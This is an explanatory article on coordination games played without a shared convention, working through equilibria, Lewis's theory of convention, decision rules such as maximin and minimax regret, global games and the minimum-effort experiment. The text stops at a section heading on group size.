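# Choosing actions in coordination games without a shared convention

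## What is a coordination game, and what does it mean to play one without a convention?

In a coordination game, two or more players choose separately, several combinations of their choices are stable, and each player does best by matching or complementing the others' choices. Two friends who have lost each other in a city play one when each decides where to wait. So do two drivers who meet on a narrow road, and two people whose phone call drops, who need one to call back while the other waits. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to such games in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and the philosopher David Lewis based a theory of convention on them in 1969. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have studied them because they want separately built agents, such as self-driving cars from rival firms, to coordinate when they meet.

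People rarely notice these games in daily life because a convention has already settled them. Drivers in the United States, for example, keep right without thinking about it. The games are hard when a player shares no convention with its partner and cannot talk to it.

### Payoff tables and equilibria

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Convention* (2007), two people, here called Ana and Ben, want to have dinner together. They like the two available restaurants equally and can't contact each other. A payoff table lists what each gets from every combination of choices, with Ana's payoff first.

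| | Ben: Luigi's | Ben: Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ana: Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives them the highest payoff, given what the other player chooses. Ana's best response is to go to the same restaurant as Ben, which gives her 1 instead of 0. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others', so nobody gains by changing alone. The dinner game has one equilibrium where both go to Luigi's and another where both go to Fabio's. In a third, each of them tosses a fair coin. If Ben is equally likely to be at either restaurant, Ana's expected payoff is 1/2 wherever she goes, so tossing a coin is as good as any other choice. In this equilibrium, they meet half the time.

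Ana still cannot work out where to go. In equilibrium, she goes to Luigi's if Ben goes to Luigi's and to Fabio's if he goes to Fabio's, but she does not know which he will choose. Assuming that both players are very clever does not help. Under the theory that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten published in 1988, the most ambitious attempt to derive a single answer from rationality alone, Ana and Ben end up randomising. In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games*, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1991) note more generally that deduction from the equilibrium concept often yields no unique solution, and that a theory of how players select an equilibrium would have to supplement it.

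Lewis's *Convention* (1969) traces what happens when Ana tries to solve the problem by reasoning about Ben. To predict his choice, she imagines herself in his position. But his choice depends on what he expects her to do, which depends on what he thinks she expects him to do, and so on. If she already has an expectation at any level, she can reason from it to a choice. The reasoning alone can't give her that first expectation, though, because every step would be just as valid with "Fabio's" in place of "Luigi's".

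The trouble comes from having several equilibria. Lewis proved that in a finite two-player game with identical payoffs and only one equilibrium, the players can find it by elimination. Each rules out any action that is never a best reply to any action the partner might take, expects the partner to do the same, and repeats this until each has one action left. In the dinner game, neither player can rule out any action.

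Players without a convention face what game theorists call strategic uncertainty, which means they don't know what the other player will do even when they fully know the rules and payoffs. This uncertainty has nothing to do with distrust. *Learning How to Cooperate* (Haller and Crawford, 1990) analyses repeated coordination games in which players have identical preferences but are still uncertain how their partners will respond to a choice among equilibria.

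How much this uncertainty matters depends on the payoffs. In the dinner game, Ana should go to Luigi's if she thinks Ben is more likely than not to go there. Lewis gives another game in which both players get 3 if both take the first action and 1 if both take the second. If only the row player takes the first action, both get −26, and if only the column player takes it, both get 0. Let *p* be the row player's confidence that the partner will take the first action. The row player's expected payoff is 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*) from the first action and 1 − *p* from the second, so the first is better only if *p* is above 0.9. A row player who is 80 per cent sure that the partner will take the first action should therefore take the second, even though this gives up the chance of reaching the better equilibrium.

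### Equal, better and contested equilibria

Coordination games differ in how the players value the equilibria. The table compares the dinner game with two others.

| Game | Both take the first option | Both take the second option | The choices differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner, no preference | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stag hunt | 2, 2 (both hunt stag) | 1, 1 (both hunt hare) | stag hunter 0, hare hunter 1 |
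| Dinner, opposed preferences | 2, 1 (both at Luigi's) | 1, 2 (both at Fabio's) | 0, 0 |

When the equilibria have equal payoffs, as in the plain dinner game, the players' interests don't conflict, but they also have no reason based on payoffs to prefer one meeting place over another, as long as they both choose the same one.

The stag hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat well, but a hunter who leaves to chase a hare eats something for certain and ruins the hunt for the rest. Everyone prefers the stag equilibrium, but hunting stag is the better choice only for a player with enough confidence in the others. With two hunters and the payoffs above, hunting stag is worth 2*p* and hunting hare is worth 1, so stag is better when *p* is above one half. Now suppose there are ten hunters, all of them needed, and each of the other nine stays with an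 independent probability of 0.9. The chance that all nine stay is about 0.39, so hunting stag is worth about 0.77 and hare is the better choice, even though each companion is quite reliable. Lewis gives the extreme example of a millionaire who will divide his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them first sends him ten dollars, an offer Lewis would decline.

When the players prefer different equilibria, the game is called the battle of the sexes, after an old story about a couple planning an evening. Ana would now rather eat at Luigi's and Ben at Fabio's, but each would still rather eat together than alone. Suppose each gets a payoff of 2 from meeting at their own favourite, 1 from meeting at the other restaurant, and 0 from eating alone. This game also has an equilibrium in which both choose at random, each going to their own favourite with probability 2/3. Each then expects only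 2/3, which is less than the 1 they would get from meeting at their less favoured restaurant. If they could both see a single coin toss and both followed it, each would expect 3/2 and the arrangement would be fair, but strangers have no such shared signal.

Coordinating sometimes means doing different things. After a dropped call, one person has to call back and the other has to wait. Lewis points out that this is partly a matter of description, since if the options are "call back if I made the original call" and "call back if I did not", the two succeed by choosing the same option. When there are only two options and the players ignore the labels, matching and differing are the same problem. With more than two options, *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves that differing is easier. For example, two people who choose at random among three restaurants pick the same one a third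 of the time and different ones two thirds of the time.

Lewis's definition of a coordination problem covers all these cases. It requires that the players' interests mostly coincide and that there are at least two "proper coordination equilibria". "Proper" means that each player would do strictly worse by changing their action alone, and "coordination" means that no player would gain if any one of the others changed theirs.

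### What a convention supplies

For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that solves a recurring coordination problem because everyone expects everyone to follow it, though another regularity would also have worked. His first definition requires that everyone in the population conforms to the regularity, expects everyone else to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do. His later version adds that all this must be common knowledge, meaning roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. It also explicitly requires an alternative regularity that people would have wanted to follow if the others had followed it.

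His best example is from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where for about a decade the telephone system cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents soon settled into a practice where the original caller rang back and the other person waited. Other rules would have worked nearly as well once enough people followed them, such as having the person called ring back, or the older of the two, or whoever's name came first in the alphabet.

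Philosophers have disputed almost every clause of the analysis. Tyler Burge, for example, argued in 1975 that people can follow a convention without knowing that it has alternatives. He imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that their language is the only possible one, though it is still conventional. A player can therefore bring a private convention to a first meeting with a stranger and mistake it for common sense. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in a signalling game between language models. One model took "light on" to mean a cat and another took it to mean a dog. Each treated its own reading as the natural one, and they failed to coordinate.

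Lewis names three sources for these matching expectations. The players may have made an agreement. They may have a precedent, a past case in which they or people like them coordinated. Or one equilibrium may be salient: it stands out, and each player notices this and expects the other to notice too. Schelling called such an equilibrium a focal point.

Players who cannot communicate cannot make an agreement, and players with no shared history have no precedent to follow. Precedent also depends on a common culture, because without one, two players might draw opposite lessons from the same history. Suppose Ana called Ben yesterday, the line dropped, and Ana called back. Today Ben calls Ana and the line drops again. Ana could call back because she did last time, or Ben could because he is now the original caller. Both would continue yesterday's pattern. People mostly avoid this ambiguity because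 they find the same analogies natural. The economist Robert Sugden has argued that learning from experience always requires such a shared sense of which patterns carry over.

Goranko, Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2017), in *Rational coordination with no communication or conventions*, allow players to come from different cultures or even different galaxies, but assume a common belief that everyone knows the structure of the game and wants to win. In this sense, playing without a convention means knowing the rules and payoffs but having no shared practice for choosing an equilibrium.

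### What a player may assume about its partner

The right choice then depends on what else the player can take for granted about its partner. The possibilities form a rough ladder, from the least assumed to the most:

1. The player knows nothing about its partner.
2. The partner reasons as the player does, from the same description of the game.
3. The partner also notices the same labels, that is, the names, colours, positions or other features of the options that do not affect the payoffs.
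4. The player knows its partner's habits.

A player who knows nothing about its partner can use only the payoff table. It can still reject an option that never does better than some other option and sometimes does worse. A game of the kind Goranko and colleagues study, in which both players win (1) or both lose (0), shows how much knowing something about the partner adds.

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
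| R1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| R3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The row player can drop R1, since R2 wins whenever R1 does and in one more case. It can't yet choose between R2, which wins against C1 and C2, and R3, which wins against C2 and C3. If it assumes that the column player reasons in the same way, it can expect the column player to drop C3, because C2 wins whenever C3 does and in one more case. With C3 gone, R2 wins against everything left and R3 does not. The same reasoning leads the column player to C2, so they win without needing a label, precedent or message. Without the assumption, they might have chosen R3 and C1, each a defensible choice, and lost.

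But the same assumption doesn't help Ana and Ben choose, because the two restaurants are structurally identical in their game. Goranko and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for drivers on a narrow street and for friends choosing among meeting spots. They also found it hard to say where "purely rational" principles stop and other ways of choosing begin, so the boundary above the second rung is less sharp than it looks in a numbered list.

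For artificial agents, a shared learning rule could justify the belief that a stranger reasons as they do. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine independent designers who cannot coordinate on any particular game but can ask which general learning rule they should all adopt. Such a rule is much less than a convention, because it fixes how each agent will think about a game nobody has seen yet but leaves open which equilibrium the agents should pick.

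Shared labels can help players coordinate without changing the payoffs. If one restaurant is called "The Meeting Place", both players may choose it, provided that both read the sign and each expects the other to be guided by it. Knowledge of the partner's habits helps more, since a player who can predict its partner only needs to choose a best response. The player may get that knowledge from records of past play or by watching the partner during the game. Researchers usually frame the related problem of ad hoc teamwork, where an agent joins a team it has never trained with, as one of learning by watching during the game.

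The ladder is not perfectly regular, since someone who knows that Ben always eats at Fabio's does not have to believe that Ben reasons at all. But the order reflects how much can go wrong, because a player who assumes too much will act confidently on an expectation that its partner does not share.

### Two games to keep in mind

Two small games will serve as test cases. In both, the players always receive the same payoff, so a single number in each cell is enough. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, use a game with three actions:

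| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Action 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If both players choose action 1, or both choose action 2, each gets 2. If one chooses action 1 and the other chooses action 2, each loses 2. If either player chooses action 3, both get 1 whatever the other does.

The other game is from Hu and colleagues. Two strangers each pull one of the same ten levers. Matching pays 1 on nine of the levers and 0.9 on the tenth, and pulling different levers pays nothing. The levers have no shared names or numbers. Matching on any of the ten is an equilibrium, and no lever guarantees a payoff.

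## What can a player secure while assuming nothing about the partner?

A player who assumes nothing about the partner has only the payoff table to go on. Decision theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1940s, in which the result of an action depends on an unknown state of the world and the probability of each state is also unknown. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared several rules for such choices by the axioms they satisfy. These rules also apply to coordination games if the player treats the partner's action as the unknown state.

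### Maximin, minimax regret and equal chances

Maximin is the most cautious of these rules. The player finds the worst payoff each action could bring and takes the action whose worst payoff is highest. Experimenters call this choice the secure action.

A player using minimax regret chooses the action whose largest possible regret is smallest. An action's regret, for a given choice by the partner, is the payoff of the best reply to that choice minus the payoff of the action itself. *Iterated Regret Minimization* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) traces the idea to Niehans in 1948 and Savage in 1951, who arrived at it independently.

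The equal-chances rule does use probabilities. It rests on the principle of insufficient reason, which Morris and Shin (2000) credit to Laplace in their paper *Global Games*. Under this principle, someone with no reason to think one possibility more likely than another should give them all the same probability. The player then takes the action with the highest average payoff.

Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the player's payoff when it takes action *a* and the partner takes action *b*, and let the partner have *n* actions.

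| Rule | Score of action *a* | The player takes the action with |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | the minimum over *b* of *u*(*a*, *b*) | the highest score |
| Minimax regret | the maximum over *b* of [best reply's payoff against *b* − *u*(*a*, *b*)] | the lowest score |
| Equal chances | (1/*n*) × the sum over *b* of *u*(*a*, *b*) | the highest score |

The three-action game is an easy case for all of them.

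| | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | −2 | 4 | 1/3 |
| Action 2 | −2 | 4 | 1/3 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Action 3 has the best value in every column. It guarantees a payoff of 1, which is at most 1 less than the player could have got with another action, because the highest payoff in the game is 2. Action 1 is better only if the player thinks the partner is more than three times as likely to take action 1 as action 2, and a player who knows nothing about the partner has no reason to think so. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 each when they could have got 2 each.

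### Where the rules agree with risk dominance

With two players, two actions and a symmetric table, minimax regret and equal chances always lead to the same choice, and it is also the one that risk dominance selects. Harsanyi and Selten introduced risk dominance as a way of comparing equilibria by how dangerous they are to aim for. Take a coordination game with these payoffs to the row player, where *s* is larger than *v* and *w* is larger than *t*:

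| | Partner: A | Partner: B |
|---|---|---|
| A | *s* | *t* |
| B | *v* | *w* |

A player who takes A regrets it only if the partner takes B, and the regret is then *w* − *t*. A player who takes B regrets it only if the partner takes A, and the regret is then *s* − *v*. Minimax regret therefore leads to A when *s* − *v* is larger than *w* − *t*.

If the partner is equally likely to choose either action, the expected payoff is (*s* + *t*)/2 for A and (*v* + *w*)/2 for B, so A is better when *s* + *t* is larger than *v* + *w*.

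To determine risk dominance, Harsanyi and Selten calculate what each player would lose by being the only one to leave each equilibrium. They multiply the two players' losses, and the equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant. In a symmetric game both players lose the same amount, so the comparison is between (*s* − *v*)² and (*w* − *t*)², which again gives the same inequality.

Equivalently, A is the better choice when the player thinks the partner will take A with probability above (*w* − *t*) / [(*s* − *v*) + (*w* − *t*)]. The risk-dominant action is the one whose threshold is below one half.

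Maximin can lead players away from the outcome that is best for both. Suppose two hunters get 10 each if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter gets 3, and a hare hunter always gets 4. Maximin selects hare because it guarantees 4, while stag guarantees only 3.

| | Partner: stag | Partner: hare | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 6.5 |
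| Hare | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

A maximin player hunts hare, which avoids the risk of getting 3 instead of 4 but gives up any chance of 10. The other two rules lead to stag, which is the better choice for anyone who thinks the partner has more than a 1 in 7 chance of hunting stag. In *Minimax regret and strategic uncertainty*, Renou and Schlag (2008) attribute the problem to maximin players considering only the worst states. Players who use minimax regret focus on the states in which their choice matters most.

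*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) uses a standard form of the stag hunt in which the safe action always pays *x*, a number between 0 and 1, and the risky action pays 1 if both players take it and 0 otherwise. Both players taking the risky action is the risk-dominant equilibrium when *x* is below one half. The hunters' game above is this game with *x* = 1/7, after rescaling the payoffs. A maximin player takes the safe action for every *x* above 0, so it would choose a certain 0.01 over any chance of 1.

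Caution is much easier to defend at high values of *x*. Van Damme and Carlsson describe a bet that pays you $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and costs you $90,000 if that person declines. Accepting makes sense only if you are at least 90 per cent sure the other person will accept, and all three rules lead to refusal. They suspect that many people would hesitate even after talking it over with the other person.

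In *Smart Transformations*, Galeazzi and Franke (2015) generated thousands of random symmetric two-by-two games with payoffs from 0 to 10 and had players with different rules play them against each other. Minimax-regret players averaged 6.63 against each other and 6.65 against maximin players, who averaged 6.47 against each other. Equal-chances players scored almost exactly the same as regret players, as expected from the algebra. The margins are small and many of the games were not coordination games, but Galeazzi and Franke also proved that among players who all reason from the worst case, only regret players form an evolutionarily stable population.

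That result is about averages, and either rule can do better in a single game. *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies*, a textbook chapter on the two rules, gives an example of each case. In one game, each player gets 100 at the better equilibrium and 2 at the worse one. Two regret players reach the better equilibrium, while two maximin players choose their safe row and safe column, which together are not an equilibrium and give each player 1. In another game, two maximin players reach an equilibrium worth 100 to each, while two regret players miss it, and one gets 97 and the other 1.

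### Unequal positions, larger groups and extra options

Halpern and Pass point out that the agreement between minimax regret, equal chances and risk dominance depends on symmetry. Lewis's game with the payoff of −26 shows what can happen without it. Both players get 3 if they match on the first action, 1 if they match on the second, −26 if only the row player takes the first action, and 0 if only the column player does.

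The row player's largest regret is 27 from the first action and 3 from the second, so it takes the second. The column player's largest regret is 1 from the first action and 29 from the second, so it takes the first. They would make the same choices using maximin or by treating the partner's two actions as equally likely. Although the players have identical interests and each has reasoned soundly from the table, they miss both equilibria and get 0. Risk dominance, which compares the products of the two players' losses from deviating alone, selects the equilibrium worth 3, since 3 × 29 is more than 27 × 1. But a row player who acts on it has to trust the column player to do the same, because the row player gets −26 if the column player takes the second action.

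Opposed preferences cause a similar failure. If Ana prefers Luigi's and Ben prefers Fabio's, each goes to their own favourite under both minimax regret and equal chances, so they eat alone.

With more than two players, the rules give different recommendations even in symmetric games. Suppose it takes all three hunters to catch a stag, which is worth 1 to each, and a hare is worth *x*. The rules differ on how large *x* can be before a hunter should prefer the hare.

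| Rule | The hunter goes for the stag if *x* is below |
|---|---|
| Minimax regret | 0.50 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | 0.38 |
| Equal chances for zero, one or two companions hunting stag | 0.33 |
| Equal chances for each companion separately | 0.25 |
| Maximin | 0 |

The second figure comes from the formula in van Damme and Carlsson's stag hunt paper. Harsanyi and Selten imagine an observer who does not know how confident each hunter is and so treats every level of confidence as equally likely. The observer then expects each hunter to go for the stag with probability 1 − *x*, so the stag is the better choice if (1 − *x*)², the chance that both companions stay, is greater than *x*. The third and fourth rows show that "equal chances" is ambiguous with several partners. A player can treat every number of cooperating partners as equally likely, or give each partner an independent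 50% chance of cooperating.

The minimax-regret figure stays at one half however many hunters there are, which is hard to accept. Suppose Lewis's millionaire has a million dollars to divide among his thousand men. A man who sends his ten dollars can regret losing at most ten dollars, while a man who keeps it can regret missing a gain of 990. Under minimax regret, he should send it even though the offer fails if any one of 999 strangers holds back, because the rule ignores that some cases are far less likely than others.

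Minimax regret also makes the choice between two actions depend on which other actions are available. Suppose one hunter in the 10, 3 and 4 game has a third option that pays 12 if the partner hunts hare and −20 if the partner hunts stag. The hunter will not take it, because its largest regret is 30. But adding it raises the largest regret of stag to 9 and that of hare only to 8, so the hunter switches from stag to hare. Renou and Schlag accept this kind of dependence and cite experiments in which people's choices between two options also shifted when others were added. The dependence is still awkward for a player trying to be predictable to a stranger, because the two may not list the same options.

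The equal-chances rule has its own version of the problem, because its answer depends on how the player counts the partner's actions. In the stag hunt where a shared stag pays 2 and a hare pays 1, both actions average 1. If the player lists "hunts hare in the wood" and "hunts hare in the meadow" separately, the stag's average falls to 2/3. Nehama (2016), in *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types Using the MINTHENMAX Decision Model*, requires that any rule for ignorant players give the same answer when a possibility is split in this irrelevant way. The equal-chances rule fails this requirement, but maximin and minimax regret meet it, since copying a column changes neither the smallest nor the largest number in a row.

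### The ten levers

Every lever in the lever game has a worst payoff of 0, because the partner may pull a different one. Every lever also has a largest regret of 1, because the partner may pull a different lever on which matching pays 1. So neither maximin nor minimax regret favors any lever. If the player assumes the partner has an equal chance of pulling each lever, each ordinary lever pays 0.1 on average and the odd one pays 0.09. The player then avoids the odd lever but has no basis for choosing among the other nine.

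If a player can randomise, the rules give definite answers. To maximise its guaranteed expected payoff, it chooses probabilities that make the expected payoff the same whichever lever the partner pulls. If *q* is the probability of pulling each ordinary lever and *r* the probability of pulling the odd one, this means *q* = 0.9*r*, with 9*q* + *r* = 1. To minimise its largest expected regret, it equalises the expected regrets, so that 1 − *q* = 0.9(1 − *r*), again with 9*q* + *r* = 1.

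| | Each ordinary lever | Odd lever | What it guarantees | Average when both players do this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin mixture | 0.099 | 0.110 | a payoff of 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Minimax-regret mixture | 0.110 | 0.011 | a regret of at most 0.890 | 0.109 |
| Equal chances, ties broken at random | 0.111 | 0 | nothing | 0.111 |

All three results are far below the 0.9 that two players would get by both pulling the odd lever. The argument for pulling it relies on the partner thinking about the game's symmetry in the same way, which a player who assumes nothing can't count on. Minimax regret even gives the odd lever the least weight, because a player who misses a match there loses only 0.9.

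Ignoring the odd option is not always harmful. Halpern and Pass consider three options, where two pay *k* for a match and the third pays 1. When *k* is above 2, the minimax-regret mixture ignores the third option and chooses each of the other two with probability 1/2. Two players who follow it average *k*/2, which is more than the third option could pay. With nine ordinary levers, chance matches are much rarer, and players who ignore the odd one miss most of the payoff available.

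Worst-case reasoning helps little in a pure matching game because every option pays 0 if the partner chooses differently, whatever a match on it would pay. Minimax regret, the rule of choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, helps slightly more. An option's largest regret is the highest payoff available on the other options, so if one option is best, its largest regret is smaller than the rest and the rule selects it. If two or more options tie for best, every option has the same largest regret. Minimax regret therefore solves a game where one equilibrium pays 100 and the other pays 1, but it doesn't help Ana and Ben in the plain dinner game.

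Randomising to guarantee a payoff makes matters worse. In a matching game, the maximin mixture gives each option a probability inversely proportional to its payoff. With payoffs of 100 and 1, the player chooses the poorer option 99 per cent of the time and secures an average payoff of 0.99.

Maximin and minimax regret can also fail to rule out a dominated action. In the win-or-lose game from Goranko and colleagues, every row has a worst payoff of 0 and a largest regret of 1, so both rules rank R1 equal to R2, even though R2 matches or beats R1 whatever the partner does. A player who uses either rule should therefore discard dominated actions first.

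### Adding a little about the partner

Several theorists have tried to improve these rules by adding a small assumption about the partner. In Halpern and Pass's version, each player discards every action that does not minimise the player's largest regret, assumes that the partner has done the same, recalculates regrets in the smaller game, and repeats the process until no more actions can be discarded.

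Repeated regret minimisation is meant for games where equilibrium reasoning predicts play badly. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a sum from $2 to $100, and the one who names less earns a bonus at the other's expense. The only equilibrium is for both to name $2. Repeated regret minimisation leads to $97 when the bonus is $2, and $97 was the most successful entry when members of the Game Theory Society submitted strategies.

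It can perform badly in coordination games, as Halpern and Pass themselves show with an example. Each player has three actions. The row player's payoffs are as follows, and the column player's mirror them.

| | Partner: *a*₁ | Partner: *a*₂ | Partner: *a*₃ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| *a*₂ | −2 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| *a*₃ | 0 | −2 | 3 | 4 |

Matching on any action is an equilibrium, and matching on *a*₃ pays most. But *a*₃ has the largest regret, because a player who chooses it gets −2 when the partner plays *a*₂ and could have had 2, so both players discard it. In the game that remains, the largest regret is 2 for *a*₁ and 3 for *a*₂, so they discard *a*₂ as well. Both then play *a*₁, the equilibrium with the lowest payoff. In a version with twenty actions, they end up with 2 each when they could have had over a million. Halpern and Pass are unsure how to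 interpret this result. They doubt that people would accept so little, but note that a player who chose the highest action would lose more than half a million if the partner chose the one just below it.

The order of beliefs behind the procedure helps explain this. The player's main belief assumes nothing about the partner. The player also has a secondary belief that the partner minimises regret, but uses it only to choose among actions that the main belief leaves tied. So the player never considers whether they could both aim for *a*₃.

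Renou and Schlag instead start with players who already expect a particular equilibrium but have some doubt about it. In their minimax regret equilibrium, each player believes that the partner will play its equilibrium action with probability 1 − ε, and makes no assumption about what the partner will do with the remaining probability ε. Each player chooses an action that minimises its largest expected regret given that belief. This is Nash equilibrium when ε = 0 and minimax regret when ε = 1.

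Their definition measures how much doubt each equilibrium can withstand. For the hunters with payoffs of 10, 3 and 4, hunting stag together remains an equilibrium as long as ε is at most 6/7, and hunting hare together only as long as ε is at most 1/7. In symmetric two-by-two games, the risk-dominant equilibrium always withstands more doubt. But the definition assumes an expectation about the partner that strangers lack when they first meet. In the lever game, all ten equilibria last up to the same ε, about 0.89.

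Nehama refines maximin for players who want to meet but don't know each other's preferences among the meeting places. He imagines a street with four places, LL, L, R and RR, in that order, with distances of 10, 9 and 8 between neighbouring places. Each player starts at one of the four and would rather meet close to home, but doesn't know where the other starts.

Suppose the first player goes to one of the two ends, depending on where it starts. Wherever the second player goes, the worst case is that they miss each other. A second player who uses maximin is therefore indifferent among all four places, including L and R, where a meeting is impossible. Nehama proves that in large games of this kind, nearly every combination of strategies is an equilibrium under maximin. For the four-place street, his formula puts the share at about 97 per cent.

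Nehama's remedy, MINthenMAX, compares worst outcomes first and, if they tie, compares best outcomes. The second player now ignores L and R and heads for the nearer end. Nehama shows that MINthenMAX is the most discriminating refinement of maximin that never counts a better outcome against an action and ignores both the names of the possibilities and irrelevant splits among them.

The rule removes absurd choices, but a stranger may still not know what to do. For each of the four places, everyone going there is an equilibrium, and so is everyone going to the nearer end. In the lever game, MINthenMAX excludes the odd lever, because its best outcome is 0.9, and leaves the other nine tied.

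### A reason for equal chances

The equal-chances rule can seem arbitrary, because ignorance about a partner isn't the same as a belief that the partner is tossing a coin. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives the rule a firmer basis in two-by-two games. It shows that if players observe the payoffs with a little noise, iterated elimination of dominated strategies forces them to the risk-dominant outcome as the noise vanishes.

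In an example from Morris and Shin, two players decide separately whether to invest. Investing pays θ if both invest and θ − 1 if only one does, and staying out pays 0. Whatever the partner does, investing is better if θ is above 1, and staying out is better if θ is below 0. If θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, one where both invest and one where neither does.

Now suppose that neither player sees θ exactly. Each gets a private estimate, equal to θ plus a random error, and before the estimates arrive every value of θ is equally likely. The argument then goes step by step:

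1. A player whose estimate is below 0 stays out.
2. A player whose estimate is just above 0 thinks the partner's estimate is about as likely to be below 0 as above it. So the partner stays out with a probability of at least about one half, and investing would lose about one half on average. This player stays out too.
3. The same reasoning now applies to players whose estimates are slightly higher, because they know that partners with estimates just below theirs will stay out.
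4. An argument from the top runs the other way, starting with players whose estimates are above 1 and who therefore invest.

If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the point below which players stay out rises from 0 to 0.15, then to 0.25 and 0.31, and approaches 0.5. The point above which they invest falls to 0.5. Each player therefore invests if its estimate is above 0.5 and stays out if it is below. This is the risk-dominant choice, since a player who invests alone loses 1 − θ and one who stays out while the partner invests forgoes θ. The size of the errors does not affect the cut-off, so even tiny errors remove one of the two equilibria.

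A player exactly at the cut-off thinks the partner is equally likely to invest or stay out. This equal-chances belief follows here from the structure of the noise. Morris and Shin show that with a large population, the corresponding belief is that every proportion of investors is equally likely. They suggest that an economist can use this belief as a shortcut without supposing that people go through the whole chain of reasoning.

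The argument gives a player a reason to choose the risk-dominant action only if the player assumes a lot about the partner. Both players must know how the noise works, know that the other knows it, and trust each other to eliminate dominated strategies through many rounds. For each action, there must also be some possible payoffs that make it best whatever the partner does, because the elimination starts from those cases.

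The result is also less robust outside two-by-two games. *Equilibrium selection in global games with strategic complementarities* (2003) extends it to any number of players and actions in games where a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the others. One outcome still survives, but which one may depend on fine details of the noise. In *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2007) list the further criticism that players who also see public information, such as market prices, can coordinate on it, so several equilibria may return. In the plain dinner game, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, so the argument doesn't help Ana and Ben.

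### Is the partner an adversary?

John von Neumann originally used maximin for contests in which one player's gain is the other's loss, so the opponent wants to bring about the player's worst case. As *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis* recounts, Abraham Wald later adapted it to decisions under uncertainty by treating Nature as the opponent. In a coordination game, the partner wants roughly what the player wants, so preparing for sabotage seems perverse. In the game with payoffs of 100 and 1, the maximin mixture protects the player from a partner who would give up 100 of its own to deny the player the same amount.

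The same complaint applies to minimax regret. *Regret Minimization and Security Strategies* explains both rules by imagining opponents who can foresee the player's choice. These opponents try to minimize the player's payoff under maximin and to maximize the player's regret under minimax regret.

Players can also do badly when both want to coordinate. In the three-action game, two people who both want the payoff of 2 can lose 2 each if one picks action 1 and the other picks action 2. A player who thinks its partner is equally likely to take either action expects 0 from both, so it does better with the third action, which guarantees 1. The cautious choice is right here even with a friendly partner, because the two good equilibria are indistinguishable.

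The stag hunt with payoffs of 10, 3 and 4 is different, because the better equilibrium is obvious and a player who aims for it alone loses only 1. That equilibrium stands out because it is payoff dominant, meaning it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. Many game theorists think two well-meaning players should choose such an equilibrium, since they would agree on it if they could talk. Harsanyi and Selten ranked payoff dominance above risk dominance in their theory, but admitted that the justification was questionable.

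Van Damme and Carlsson object that this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group. Each hunter still has to predict what the other will do, and a partner with the same interests may hunt hare because it doubts that the hunter will risk the stag. They add that subjects in experiments often fail to reach the better equilibrium. Two maximin players would never find out that they had been too careful, because each would see the other hunt hare and be glad not to have gone after the stag alone.

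## Do people take the safe action or the efficient one?

The best-known experiment on this question uses a game in which maximin, minimax regret and payoff dominance each lead to a different action. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had each member of a group choose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others. In dollars, each member then earned

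0.60 + 0.20 × (the lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (the member's own effort).

Economists call this the minimum-effort game, or the weakest-link game. It resembles a team that can't hand in its report until the slowest member finishes, so extra work by the others is wasted. Each player does best by matching the lowest effort among the others, so there is an equilibrium at each of the seven levels, and everyone earns more at the higher ones.

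| Effort | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Payoff if everyone chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 1.30 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.20 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

A maximin player chooses effort 1, which yields 0.70 whatever the others do. Payoff dominance selects 7. A player who minimizes maximum regret chooses 4. If the lowest effort among the others is *m*, the best reply is to match it, which yields 0.60 + 0.10*m*. Any other effort yields 0.10 less for each step above or below *m*. Effort 4 is never more than three steps from *m*, so its regret is at most 0.30, the lowest maximum in the table.

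### The effect of group size

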